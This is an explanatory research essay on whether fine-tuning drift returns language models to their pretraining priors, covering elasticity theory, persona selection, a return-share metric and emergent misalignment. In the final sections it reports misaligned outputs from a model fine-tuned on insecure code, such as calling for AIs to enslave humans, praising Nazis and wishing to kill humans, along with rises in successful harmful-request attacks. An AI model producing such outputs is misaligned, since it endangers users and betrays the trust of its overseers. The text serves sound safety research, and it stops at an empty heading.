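# Whether fine-tuning drift returns language models to their pretraining priors

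## What it would mean for a fine-tuned model to return to its base model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, usually on a fairly small set of examples and for a particular job. It often changes more than the job requires. For example, a model that a firm fine-tunes on harmless customer-service transcripts may then refuse fewer dangerous requests. Drift is this kind of unintended shift in a model's values or dispositions. One explanation of drift is that the model is returning to what it was before its developer trained it to be a polite assistant. Whether that is right depends on what the model was before and what would count as returning.

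### Pretraining and the base model

A large language model begins as a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning methods by the AI company Thinking Machines, says that leading models have upwards of a trillion weights, or adjustable numbers, and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. The base model is the network that pretraining produces, before any further training. On model-sharing sites, "base model" also means the model a fine-tune started from, whatever training that model has had, but the question of return only makes sense with the strict meaning.

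A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full assistant training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

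Predicting text well requires modeling the people who wrote it and the people who appear in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them wants and believes. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns to imitate novelists, forum cranks, nurses, politicians and fictional robots. Each such character, with its typical traits and way of speaking, is a persona.

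The base model has no fixed persona of its own. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares it to the answering player in a game of twenty questions who never settles on an object. Each answer rules out some objects and leaves a set that fits all the answers so far. Similarly, a stretch of text narrows down who might be speaking without fixing on one speaker. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes the model as maintaining a probability distribution over possible characters. This describes the model's behaviour, and the 2023 paper states explicitly that it does not imply a list of characters stored inside the network.

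The pretraining prior is the set of probabilities that a base model gives to different answers and characters before any later training. A fine-tuned model that returned to its base model would return to this prior, which includes a mixture of characters, many of them decent.

### Post-training

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if the user formats a request as one turn in a written dialogue and lets the model fill in the reply. Marks and colleagues recount that one early group of researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the request. Post-training makes this assistant behavior permanent by changing the weights. Lambert divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict good answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference training, of which reinforcement learning from human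 feedback is the best-known form, rewards whole responses that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. The result of post-training is the assistant that the public uses, which is also the starting model for any further fine-tuning.

The idea that a fine-tuned model can return to its base model implies that post-training leaves most of the base model's behavior intact beneath a shallow change. Researchers disagree about how deep the change goes. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found evidence that it is shallow. When they gave base models a few example exchanges and rough hints about content, the answers resembled an aligned model's answers as closely as aligned models' answers resemble one another. But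 the hints supplied part of the answer, so the experiment shows that base models can produce such answers with help, but not that they tend to produce them on their own.

Lambert rejects the claim that alignment is superficial. He points out that base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning learn to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change in style. Reinforcement learning also uses a growing share of compute. For the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, it took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and Lambert reports that the share has grown since. Findings from lightly post-trained models may therefore not apply to the newest ones.

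### Fine-tuning, LoRA and derivatives

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network, which takes a lot of memory for a big model. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. A network's weights are stored in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices alongside it, and the network then runs on W plus a scaled copy of their product. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 16 hold 131,072 in total, less than 1 percent as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

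Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, which are the usual size in post-training, but fell behind when the data exceeded what its thin matrices could hold. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. A pattern of drift found in LoRA-trained models therefore may not appear in fully tuned ones, and has to be checked there separately.

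LoRA freezes the weights of the starting model, including all the changes made by post-training. Deleting the thin matrices therefore restores the starting model, not the base model. Fine-tuning adds a further change without removing the earlier ones, so if a derivative returns to its base model, it does so in behaviour, because the new change happens to cancel much of what post-training did.

For the purposes of drift, a derivative is a model made by training a starting model further. Surveys of the field define the term more broadly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts any model that starts from another's weights and adds training, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) or merging with other models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site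 for sharing them. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Five of its eighteen direct children were fine-tunes, and the rest were quantized copies.

That ratio matters when reading the headline figures, which are large. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported in August that Alibaba puts the number of derivatives of its Qwen models at more than 300,000. Hugging Face's count for the same summer, quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448 on its site, with some 180 to 210 new ones a day. The first total is about twice the second, and neither measures how many models' values might have moved. Even a small fraction of either total would be thousands of models, most of which no safety researcher will examine individually, so a rule that predicted the direction of drift would be useful.

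### Three answers

The return view holds that the base model's distribution comes back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the word elasticity for the tendency of post-trained models to "revert to the behavior distribution formed during the pretraining phase" when training continues. They base their argument on data compression and the far greater size of the pretraining data. Under their strict formal definition, an aligned model is elastic if a simple operation, with a dataset much smaller than the alignment set, yields a model whose distance from the original base model is below a fixed bound. The definition leaves the choice of distance open, and whether a model counts as elastic depends heavily on that choice.

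On the selection view, which comes mainly from Marks and colleagues, fine-tuning selects a different character that the base model had already learned. The fine-tuning examples act as evidence about what sort of person would give such answers, and the model shifts toward that sort of person. Here too the characters come from pretraining, but the fine-tuning data determines which one the model adopts, and it may be one that was rare in the base model's ordinary output.

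The new-values view is that training can produce dispositions found in neither earlier model. Its opponents acknowledge uncertainties that leave room for this view but are not evidence for it. Marks and colleagues grant that a post-trained network does not take all its internal representations from pretraining. They add that the inherited ones may be easier to interpret, in which case current research would overstate how much is inherited. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory for general readers, leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text.

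The views differ on what should happen when the fine-tuning data changes. If drift is a return to the base model, models tuned on quite different data should all move in the same direction, some further than others. If drift is selection, the direction should depend on the character that the data suggests. If fine-tuning creates new values, the model should behave in ways that ordinary prompting cannot elicit from the base model or the starting model. Each view can be right about some cases, and a single fine-tuned model may show all three effects.

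### Less safe is not the same as more base-like

A typical safety test counts how often a model refuses harmful requests. A drop in that count after fine-tuning is not enough to show that the model has moved back toward its base model. The base model refuses little, but so do many other models. One complies with everything in a cheerful tone, another is hostile to the user, and a third no longer detects a dangerous request when it is phrased as a work task. The base model behaves differently from all three. When given a request for something dangerous in plain text, it may supply it, continue with a second question, or write a forum reply that tells the asker off.

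Measurements in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the same confusion. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. This activity varied mainly by how much the role resembled the ordinary assistant, with consultant, reviewer and analyst at one end and ghost, bard and hermit at the other. They then asked a model to play a role and followed up with a harmful question. Roles farther from the assistant tended to produce more harmful answers, but the correlations were moderate (0.39 to 0.52), leaving most of the variation between roles unexplained. For example, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

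Those roles came from prompts rather than fine-tuning, so they are not direct evidence about drift. They do show that leaving the assistant persona is different from becoming harmful. Leaving it is also different from approaching the base model. When Lu and colleagues pushed the internal activity of two base models toward the assistant end of the line, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Parts of the assistant persona therefore existed before post-training, and a derivative that turned into a demon would have moved away from those parts of the base model as well as from its starting model.

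### Return share and residual

The remedy is to score several traits at once and look at the direction of movement. Let I be the list of the starting model's trait scores, B the base model's and F the derivative's. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per trait. B − I is the arrow from the starting model to the base model, and F − I is the arrow that the derivative has actually travelled. The return share is

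r = (F − I)·(B − I) / |B − I|²

where the dot stands for multiplying the two arrows trait by trait and adding up the products, and the bars stand for length. An r of 0 means no net movement toward the base model and an r of 1 means that the derivative has covered the whole distance. It can exceed 1, if the derivative overshoots, or fall below 0, as it might for a model whose tuning made it refuse even more than before.

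The residual is the length of the vector left after subtracting r(B − I) from F − I. It measures movement off the line between the two earlier models, so it is zero for a pure return.

The following numbers are invented. They score three traits from 0 to 1: refusal of harmful requests, flattery and hostility.

| Model | Refusal | Flattery | Hostility | Return share | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
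| Starting model, I | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model, B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Derivative F1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Derivative F2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | about 0.54 | about 0.36 |

The arrow B − I is (−0.6, 0.2, 0.1), and its squared length is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.41. The arrow from I to F1 is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.05). Multiplying the two arrows entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.205, and 0.205 / 0.41 = 0.50. F1 is exactly halfway along the line from I to B, with no movement off that line.

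For F2 the arrow is (−0.3, 0, 0.4). The products add up to 0.18 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.22, which gives r ≈ 0.54. Subtracting that share of B − I leaves roughly (0.02, −0.11, 0.35), which has a length of about 0.36. F2 has moved 0.5 in total, slightly more of it sideways than toward the base model.

Both derivatives have lost the same refusals. A tester who measured only refusal would find r = 0.50 and a residual of zero for each, because a single trait can only move toward or away from the base model's value. Only F1 is a pure return. When the other traits are included, F2 has the higher return share, but its hostility is four times the base model's average, which a return to the base model could not produce. The return share should therefore always be reported with the residual.

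The two numbers cannot settle what would produce a nonzero residual. B is an average over a mixture of characters, and almost any single character from the mixture will differ from that average. F2 could be a spiteful persona that the base model could already produce, or it could be something new. To find out, one would have to test whether suitable prompts can make the base model behave like F2, much as Lake and colleagues used prompts to get assistant-like answers from base models. A residual of zero does not rule out selection either, because the training data may happen to favour a character who lies on the line. Varying the training data is the better test in that case.

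The biggest problem in real measurements is measuring B. A base model does not follow instructions, so testers have to put their questions inside text for it to continue, and that text affects the scores. Suppose a few polite sample dialogues shifted the invented base model to (0.6, 0.3, 0.05). F1 would then count as having returned completely, with r = 1, although F1 had not changed. The choice of traits and their scales also affects the result, as does noise. A residual cannot be negative, so random error in the scores makes even a pure return look slightly off the line. Testers therefore need to know how large a residual appears when they test the same model twice.

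### Averages and whole distributions

Trait scores are averages over many answers, so quite different models can have the same score. The invented base model's hostility of 0.1 might come from one very hostile answer in ten and nine polite ones. A fine-tuned model that was slightly hostile in every answer would also score 0.1. This would look like a return in the table, but only the base model's average would have come back, not its mix of characters. A full test of the return view has to compare the distribution of scores across answers as well as the average.

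One way to test whether a fine-tuned model has returned to its base model is to give both the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each token. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared a base model, its post-trained version and a derivative trained on insecure code. After the words "I wish I could", the post-trained model put most of its probability on a few helpful continuations, while the base model and the derivative spread theirs more widely. Giordani takes this similarity as a sign of return. Comparing token probabilities is the right kind of test, but a similar spread is weak evidence by itself because two models can spread their probability equally widely over different words.

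Greater variety in a model's answers need not mean that its values have changed. Lake and colleagues examined the common finding that alignment makes answers less diverse. They concluded that much of the loss came from dropping irrelevant and unhelpful material and from combining into one long answer what the base model would have spread over several. A derivative that stopped combining answers this way would give more varied answers, and would look more like its base model in that respect, even if its values stayed the same.

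A model can also return to its original scores while retaining effects of the training in between. In experiments in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained models toward a behaviour, then trained them back until the behaviour score returned to its original level. In every task and all three repetitions, the models still gave the first round's training text a higher probability than the untouched model did. The difference was generally larger when the first round was longer. The paper describes this as compatible with elasticity but argues that a pull toward pretraining cannot explain it alone. A derivative could therefore, in principle, have a return share of 1 and no residual on every measured trait, yet still differ from its base model because of the intervening training.

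## The elasticity argument: why alignment would be lost first

The return view rests on the premise that post-training is shallow. The best-known version of this premise is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023) after turning a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. In their view, a model learns almost everything it knows during pretraining, and alignment mostly teaches it which format and style to use with people. Lake and colleagues got base models to produce assistant-like answers by prompting alone, and they count this as further support. They conclude that current alignment methods capture useful behaviour that the base model already had, but do not extend it.

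Ji and colleagues (ACL 2025) give a reason to expect shallow changes to be fragile. Shallowness alone doesn't imply fragility, because a model could keep a style it learned from 1,000 examples through a great deal of later training. The paper divides elasticity into resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a base model to keep its original distribution while someone tries to align it. Rebound is how quickly an aligned model reverts when someone trains it in the opposite direction. The paper attributes both to the pretraining data vastly outnumbering the alignment data.

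### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If a sender and a receiver both have the model, the sender only needs to transmit what the model can't predict. A token with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a probability of 1/8 takes three. Pretraining minimises the average number of bits per token, apart from the choice of units. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, models trained mainly on text compressed other kinds of data better than compressors designed for those kinds, not counting the size of the models.

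Ji and colleagues use compression to compare how well one model fits several datasets. They write every response as a string of 0s and 1s and arrange the strings in a token tree. Each node has a branch for 0, a branch for 1 and a leaf where a response can end. A leaf's weight is the probability of the response that ends there, and any other node's weight is the sum of its children's weights. They cut the tree at depth d and encode the remaining paths with Huffman coding, a standard scheme that gives more common items shorter codes. They split responses longer than d into pieces and encode each piece.

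When a model compresses several datasets jointly, it uses one tree whose weights are averages over the datasets, weighted by dataset size. A joint tree for a thousand parts of pretraining data and one part of alignment data is therefore almost identical to the pretraining tree. The normalized compression rate of a dataset is its average code length minus log M, where M is the number of leaves in that dataset's own tree. Log M is the code length when all leaves are treated as equally likely, so subtracting it makes datasets with few possible answers comparable to datasets with many.

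### The theorem

The main result, Theorem 3.2, concerns a model trained on pretraining data (D1), alignment data (D2) and later fine-tuning data (D3), which Ji and colleagues call a perturbation. They define k as |D1|/|D2| and l as |D3|/|D2|, and assume that k is very large and l very small. They conclude that as D3 grows, the fit to D2 changes k times as fast as the fit to D1, up to a constant factor, so a little extra training weakens the effect of alignment far more than that of pretraining. The proof assumes that the response probabilities in all three trees follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for each dataset.

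In an invented example with k = 1,000, the pretraining data contain 3,000,000 answers to some question, a third of them neutral, a third polite and a third rude. The alignment data add 3,000 polite answers. A model trained on all the data gives each kind of answer a probability equal to its share of the total. Someone then adds 30 rude answers, so that l = 0.01. The code for each alignment answer becomes about 14 millionths of a bit longer, while the average code for a pretraining answer becomes about 14 billionths of a bit shorter. The fit to the alignment data therefore worsens by about a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data improves.

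The factor k comes from the difference in size between the two datasets. Before the rude answers arrive, the model's probabilities match the combined data exactly, which gives that data the shortest possible total code. A tiny change in the probabilities therefore leaves the total almost the same, so if the code for the pretraining data gets shorter, the code for the alignment data must get longer by almost the same amount. Because there are a thousand times fewer alignment answers, the code for each one lengthens by about a thousand times as much as the code for each pretraining answer shortens.

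This reasoning works without the Pareto assumption, but only if the older data contains answers like the new ones. If the older data had no rude answers, adding 30 of them would lengthen the code of every older answer by the same amount, and the factor k would disappear.

Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both springs, and force equals stiffness times stretch, so a spring a thousand times stiffer stretches a thousandth as far. For a language model, dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and stretch corresponds to the change in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and the dataset, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The analogy suggests more than the theorem shows, because a stretched spring returns on its own when released, while a model's weights don't change until someone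 trains it again.

### Which way the fit moves

Different versions of the theorem have different signs. In an earlier version of the paper, both normalized rates rise as D3 grows. If the rate is a code length, a rise means a worse fit, which agrees with the conclusion that models forget their alignment. But the proof puts a minus sign in front of the code length, so a rise means a better fit. Read literally, this version implies that the added data improves the fit to both datasets.

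A later version drops the minus sign and has the rates move in opposite directions, so that the pretraining data fit better and the alignment data worse. Those signs agree with the conclusion, but the proof gets them by discarding a term of order 1/k², which is as large as the difference being calculated. Restoring the term reverses both signs, so the fit to the pretraining data gets slightly worse and the fit to the alignment data gets better. This happens because the proof treats the three datasets as unrelated and nearly all the combined data come from pretraining, so adding unrelated data mostly moves the model away from pretraining.

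A restatement on the project's Peking University page avoids this problem by also assuming that the pretraining data have three equal parts, one resembling the alignment data and another resembling the perturbation data. The invented case has the same form and produces the signs that Ji and colleagues intended.

The extra assumption limits what the theorem can predict. The model's fit to the alignment data worsens because the new data resemble a different part of the pretraining data. If the 30 new answers had been polite, the fit would have improved by the same arithmetic. So even if the elasticity argument is right, the direction of drift depends on the fine-tuning data, as the selection view also holds.

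### The resistance experiments

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models on a dataset in three equal portions and saved a snapshot after each portion. They collected the snapshots' answers to held-out prompts, then trained the snapshots on one another's answers. Forward alignment means training an earlier snapshot on a later one's answers, and inverse alignment means training a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers. If models resist alignment, inverse alignment should be easier than forward alignment.

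For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the training loss between the first two snapshots was 0.2018 forward and 0.1589 inverse. The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of snapshots. Some gaps were tiny. On TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, one pair of Llama2-7B snapshots gave 0.1721 forward and 0.1719 inverse.

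The forward and inverse losses come from different texts, which makes them hard to compare. A model's loss can't fall below the unpredictability of the text, and earlier snapshots may have written more predictable answers. The later version of the paper therefore adds a comparison using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match however varied the text is. For the first two snapshots of Llama2-7B, the divergence was 0.4568 forward and 0.2796 inverse, so the asymmetry is probably real.

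The explanation is less secure. Ji and colleagues argue that ordinary transfer learning, in which earlier training makes related material easier to learn, cannot account for the results. If it could, the second snapshot should learn the third's answers more easily than the first does. They report that it does not, but their figures mostly show the opposite. The second snapshot had the lower loss in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, all but Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on Alpaca. The experiment also never trains a model back to its base model, because every snapshot has already had some fine-tuning.

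### The rebound experiments

The rebound experiments are closer to real drift. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one task, the examples were favourable and unfavourable IMDb film reviews, and a classifier measured the share of the model's continuations that were favourable. In the other, the examples were safe and unsafe answers from the BeaverTails safety dataset, and a scoring model rated the responses.

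Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster when the negative training began. The decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the initial drop to rebound and the later slowdown to resistance, arguing that the model is by then close to its pretraining distribution. They found similar patterns when they replaced the second round of supervised training with each of four preference-training methods.

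The effect also remained when the order was reversed, with negative examples first and positive ones second. Elasticity therefore doesn't pull models towards bad behaviour in particular. It predicts that a model will lose whatever small amount of training came last, so a harmful fine-tune should be about as easy to undo as a safe one.

A slowing decline is weak evidence that a model has returned to its base model's behavior. The second round of data was the opposite of the first, so it would have lowered the score even without any pull from pretraining. Learning curves also usually flatten as a model fits its new data. Whether a pull toward pretraining is needed to explain the fast early fall is a separate dispute.

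The later version of the paper has a better test, which measures the distance to the base model directly. Ji and colleagues trained base models on safe answers and recorded the KL divergence from the original. They then counted how many unsafe answers they had to train on before the divergence fell below 0.01.

| Safe examples | Llama2-7B: divergence after safe training | Llama2-7B: unsafe examples needed | Gemma-2B: divergence after safe training | Gemma-2B: unsafe examples needed |
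|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 961 | 0.18 | 923 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 844 | 0.21 | 853 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 801 | 0.24 | 709 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 729 | 0.25 | 598 |

These models came back very close to their base models, and the ones that had moved farthest needed the fewest examples to do so. This is the paper's best evidence for a return. But with 1,000 safe examples, undoing the training took almost as many unsafe ones, so these runs do not meet the formal definition of elasticity, which requires a much smaller dataset. With 10,000 safe examples, the unsafe set was 6 to 7 percent as large, which fits the definition better.

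The test is also biased towards finding a return. Safe and unsafe answers are opposites, so a base model that gives some of each probably lies between a model trained on safe answers and one trained on unsafe answers. A model moving from safe to unsafe would then pass near the base model whether or not anything pulled it there. Training stopped at the threshold, so the counts cannot show whether the models would have stayed there or gone past it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* also showed experimentally that a model can be close to the base model on one measure and still retain traces of the first round of training.

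### Model size and pretraining data

If the size of the pretraining data causes elasticity, more pretraining should strengthen it. Ji and colleagues tested this on TinyLlama, a small model with published checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. Among checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, the later ones lost their positive scores faster at first and more slowly afterwards. At 0.1 trillion tokens, negative examples barely changed the model's output, but the effect was clear by 0.5 trillion. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones rebounded more strongly, and a Qwen model with 72 billion showed the effect too.

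The TinyLlama results go in the predicted direction, but the ratio k does not explain where the effect begins. At about 300 tokens each, 10,000 film reviews total about three million tokens. At 0.1 trillion tokens, the pretraining data were already more than 30,000 times as large, yet the effect was almost absent. Something else that changes during pretraining must also matter.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Finetune* suggests one alternative explanation. The study examined intermediate checkpoints from the OLMo and Amber model families and found that extended pretraining can make a model worse after post-training. Later checkpoints may simply be easier to disturb, which would make their scores fall faster under negative training, whatever direction they were moving in. The result for model size has a similar alternative explanation, because larger models tend to learn more from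 each example, including negative ones.

### From faster loss to a return

The theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, but real models are trained on one dataset after another. During fine-tuning, the model usually sees none of its pretraining data, so the size of that data doesn't directly protect the model's fit to it. With enough training on D3 alone, a model can lose its fit to the pretraining data too.

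In the invented case, the 3,000 polite answers raise the polite share only from 33.33 to 33.40 percent. To make the model polite 95 percent of the time, its developer would have to add 37 million polite answers, more than twelve times the amount of pretraining data. Real post-training changes a model's behaviour far more with far less data, so a real model is not a simple average of all its training data.

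A defender of the theorem could reply that only pretraining text relevant to the same prompts should count, and that base models have seen fairly little text formatted as a chat with an assistant. That is reasonable, but it makes the effective k much smaller than the ratio of the full dataset sizes and leaves its value unknown. Ji and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that real datasets share many features and the theory has no good way yet to separate them into distinct distributions.

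A faster loss of alignment also does not determine where the model ends up. The invented case shows this when the shares of neutral, polite and rude answers are treated as three traits. The base model has them in equal thirds, and the aligned model is slightly more polite. As rude answers arrive, the model moves partly toward the base model and partly sideways, toward rudeness. It is closest to the base model after 1,500 rude answers, at 87 percent of its original distance. After 3,000 it is back at its original distance, with a return share of only 0.5, and further rude answers move it farther away.

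So even where the theorem holds exactly, a model can lose its alignment first and still not return to its base model. With only polite and rude answers, a model moving from mostly polite to mostly rude would have to pass through the base model's even split. The experiments with safe and unsafe answers are close to this two-way case. Most fine-tuning data are not the opposite of the alignment data, so the three-way case is a better guide to them.

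Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the Pareto distribution rather than establishing it from data. They also say that cost kept them from following models systematically through all of pretraining and alignment, and that they could not determine how much pretraining data is needed for elasticity. They suggest making the datasets for different training goals more equal in size, or cleaning the pretraining data, which they consider effective but expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* likewise treats elasticity as a reason to work on pretraining data directly.

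### Elasticity in single training examples

The theorem treats the fine-tuning data as a whole, but some examples may move a model back toward its pretrained behavior more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ranked training examples by gradient norm, which measures how strongly an example pushes on the model's weights. The norm tends to be large when the starting model's answer would have been very different from the example's. The researchers expected high-norm examples to undo alignment, because these examples might show where alignment had changed the model most.

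They fine-tuned the post-trained versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on parts of Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. Each run used the 3,000 examples with the highest gradients, the 3,000 nearest the median ("moderate"), or 3,000 chosen at random. They then measured the KL divergence from the base model and from the starting model, and the percentage of harmful requests in a standard test set that succeeded. Before fine-tuning, 2.1% of these requests succeeded on Qwen and 3.2% on Llama.

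| Starting model | Examples | Divergence from base model | Divergence from starting model | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | High gradient | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate gradient | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High gradient | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradient | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9 |

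This is better evidence about ordinary drift than the rebound experiments, because the starting models were finished assistants and the data were harmless. In both families, the high-gradient derivative was closest to the base model, farthest from the starting model and least safe. The Llama derivative still stayed much closer to its starting model than to its base model, so its return was far from complete. KL divergences do not add up like ordinary distances, so these figures cannot give a return share or a residual.

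High-gradient examples also move a model farther overall, which may explain some of its movement toward the base model. Bach and colleagues report that capping gradient size was not enough to prevent the damage, which suggests that the kind of example also matters. They also compared the examples' gradients with the direction in weight space from the aligned model back to the base model. Across all the weights, the similarity was close to zero, as it usually is between two directions in a space with billions of dimensions, so they looked only at the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most within each part of the network.

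In one part of Qwen's final layer, the similarity was 0.119 for high-gradient examples and 0.104 for moderate ones, where 1 means the same direction. In one part of Llama's final layer, the figures were 0.104 and 0.102. The middle layers showed no effect in either model. The differences are small, and Bach and colleagues call the results preliminary support for elasticity.

Many of the high-gradient examples also came from tasks such as classification and factual questions, where the right answer is a few words long and an assistant would normally write much more. Training on them teaches a model to be brief, which could bring its token probabilities closer to the base model's without changing its values. The rise in successful attacks shows that the model also became less safe, but the briefer style may have caused both changes. Refusals usually include an apology and an explanation, so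 a model that has learned to answer in a few words may be less likely to refuse.

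## The case that misaligned fine-tunes are going back to base-model behaviour

Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, is the most closely studied kind of drift. Several researchers explain it as a return to the base model. In their view, the new training weakens the restraints that post-training added, exposing harmful answers that were already in the base model, rather than teaching malice. Such a return would be more surprising here than in the rebound experiments, because the fine-tuning data usually concern something else, such as computer code, rather than being the opposite of the alignment data.

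### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in early 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for simple Python programs, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the reply did not mention. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the reply also gives everyone on the computer permission to read, change and run the copy.

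The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans said that when his team asked the model for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it answered that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. Other answers praised the Nazis or gave dangerous advice without a warning. Most answers were still normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 preregistered questions.

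The team also trained two control models, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code. In the second control's training data, the user asked for the flaws and gave a legitimate reason, such as testing a security scanner. Evans reported essentially no misalignment in either model. The second control, usually called "educational", is more informative because it learned to write exactly the same programs as the misaligned model. Any version of the return view has to explain why training on identical replies undoes alignment under only one of the two framings.

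The effect varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, where 7.5 percent of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.2 percent after secure code. Of twelve open models, only two showed a significant gap in both of their training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure training in all four large model families it covers. The educational control failed in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where Nadaf found 4.5 to 8.0 percent misaligned answers after educational code and 1.8 to 5.2 percent after insecure code.

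### Token probabilities in three versions of one model

Giordani made the fullest case that misaligned fine-tunes return to base-model behaviour, using three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: base, post-trained and fine-tuned on the insecure code. One test used a harmful answer from the original experiment, in which the speaker wishes to kill humans who are dangerous to it. As the answer became more unethical, the post-trained model assigned its words lower and lower probabilities. The base and fine-tuned models both assigned them much higher probabilities, in very similar patterns.

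The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because it also appears on harmless text. Giordani measured nine sets of 400 answers, five of which appear below. The log probability is a sum over all the tokens in an answer, and a value closer to zero means the model gives the answer a higher probability. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Text | Log probability: starting model | Base model | Derivative | Entropy: starting model | Base model | Derivative |
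|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (harmless) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 | 1.11 | 1.98 | 1.38 |
| TruthfulQA (harmless) | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 | 1.14 | 2.19 | 1.40 |
| Toxic | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 | 1.14 | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| Toxic QA | −711.7 | −626.8 | −635.6 | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Insecure code | −105.4 | −49.7 | −18.3 | 0.65 | 1.14 | 0.79 |

Giordani acknowledges that harmless and harmful text gave much the same pattern. On the return view, the erosion is therefore general. But the cause could also be style. An assistant model assigns higher probability to its own phrasing than to other people's, and training on thousands of code-only replies could weaken this difference. Secure code might weaken it just as much. Giordani did not test a model trained on either of the control datasets, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

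The two measures also give different estimates of how far the derivative has moved. For the Alpaca answers, the return share is 42.0 / 28.6 = 1.47 by log probability and 0.27 / 0.87 = 0.31 by entropy. Across all nine datasets, the shares run from 0.90 to 1.57 by log probability and from 0.25 to 0.44 by entropy. In a pure return, every measure would give the same share. The derivative assigns most of these texts a higher probability than the base model does, but its next-token predictions have much lower entropy.

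### Gradients for identical code

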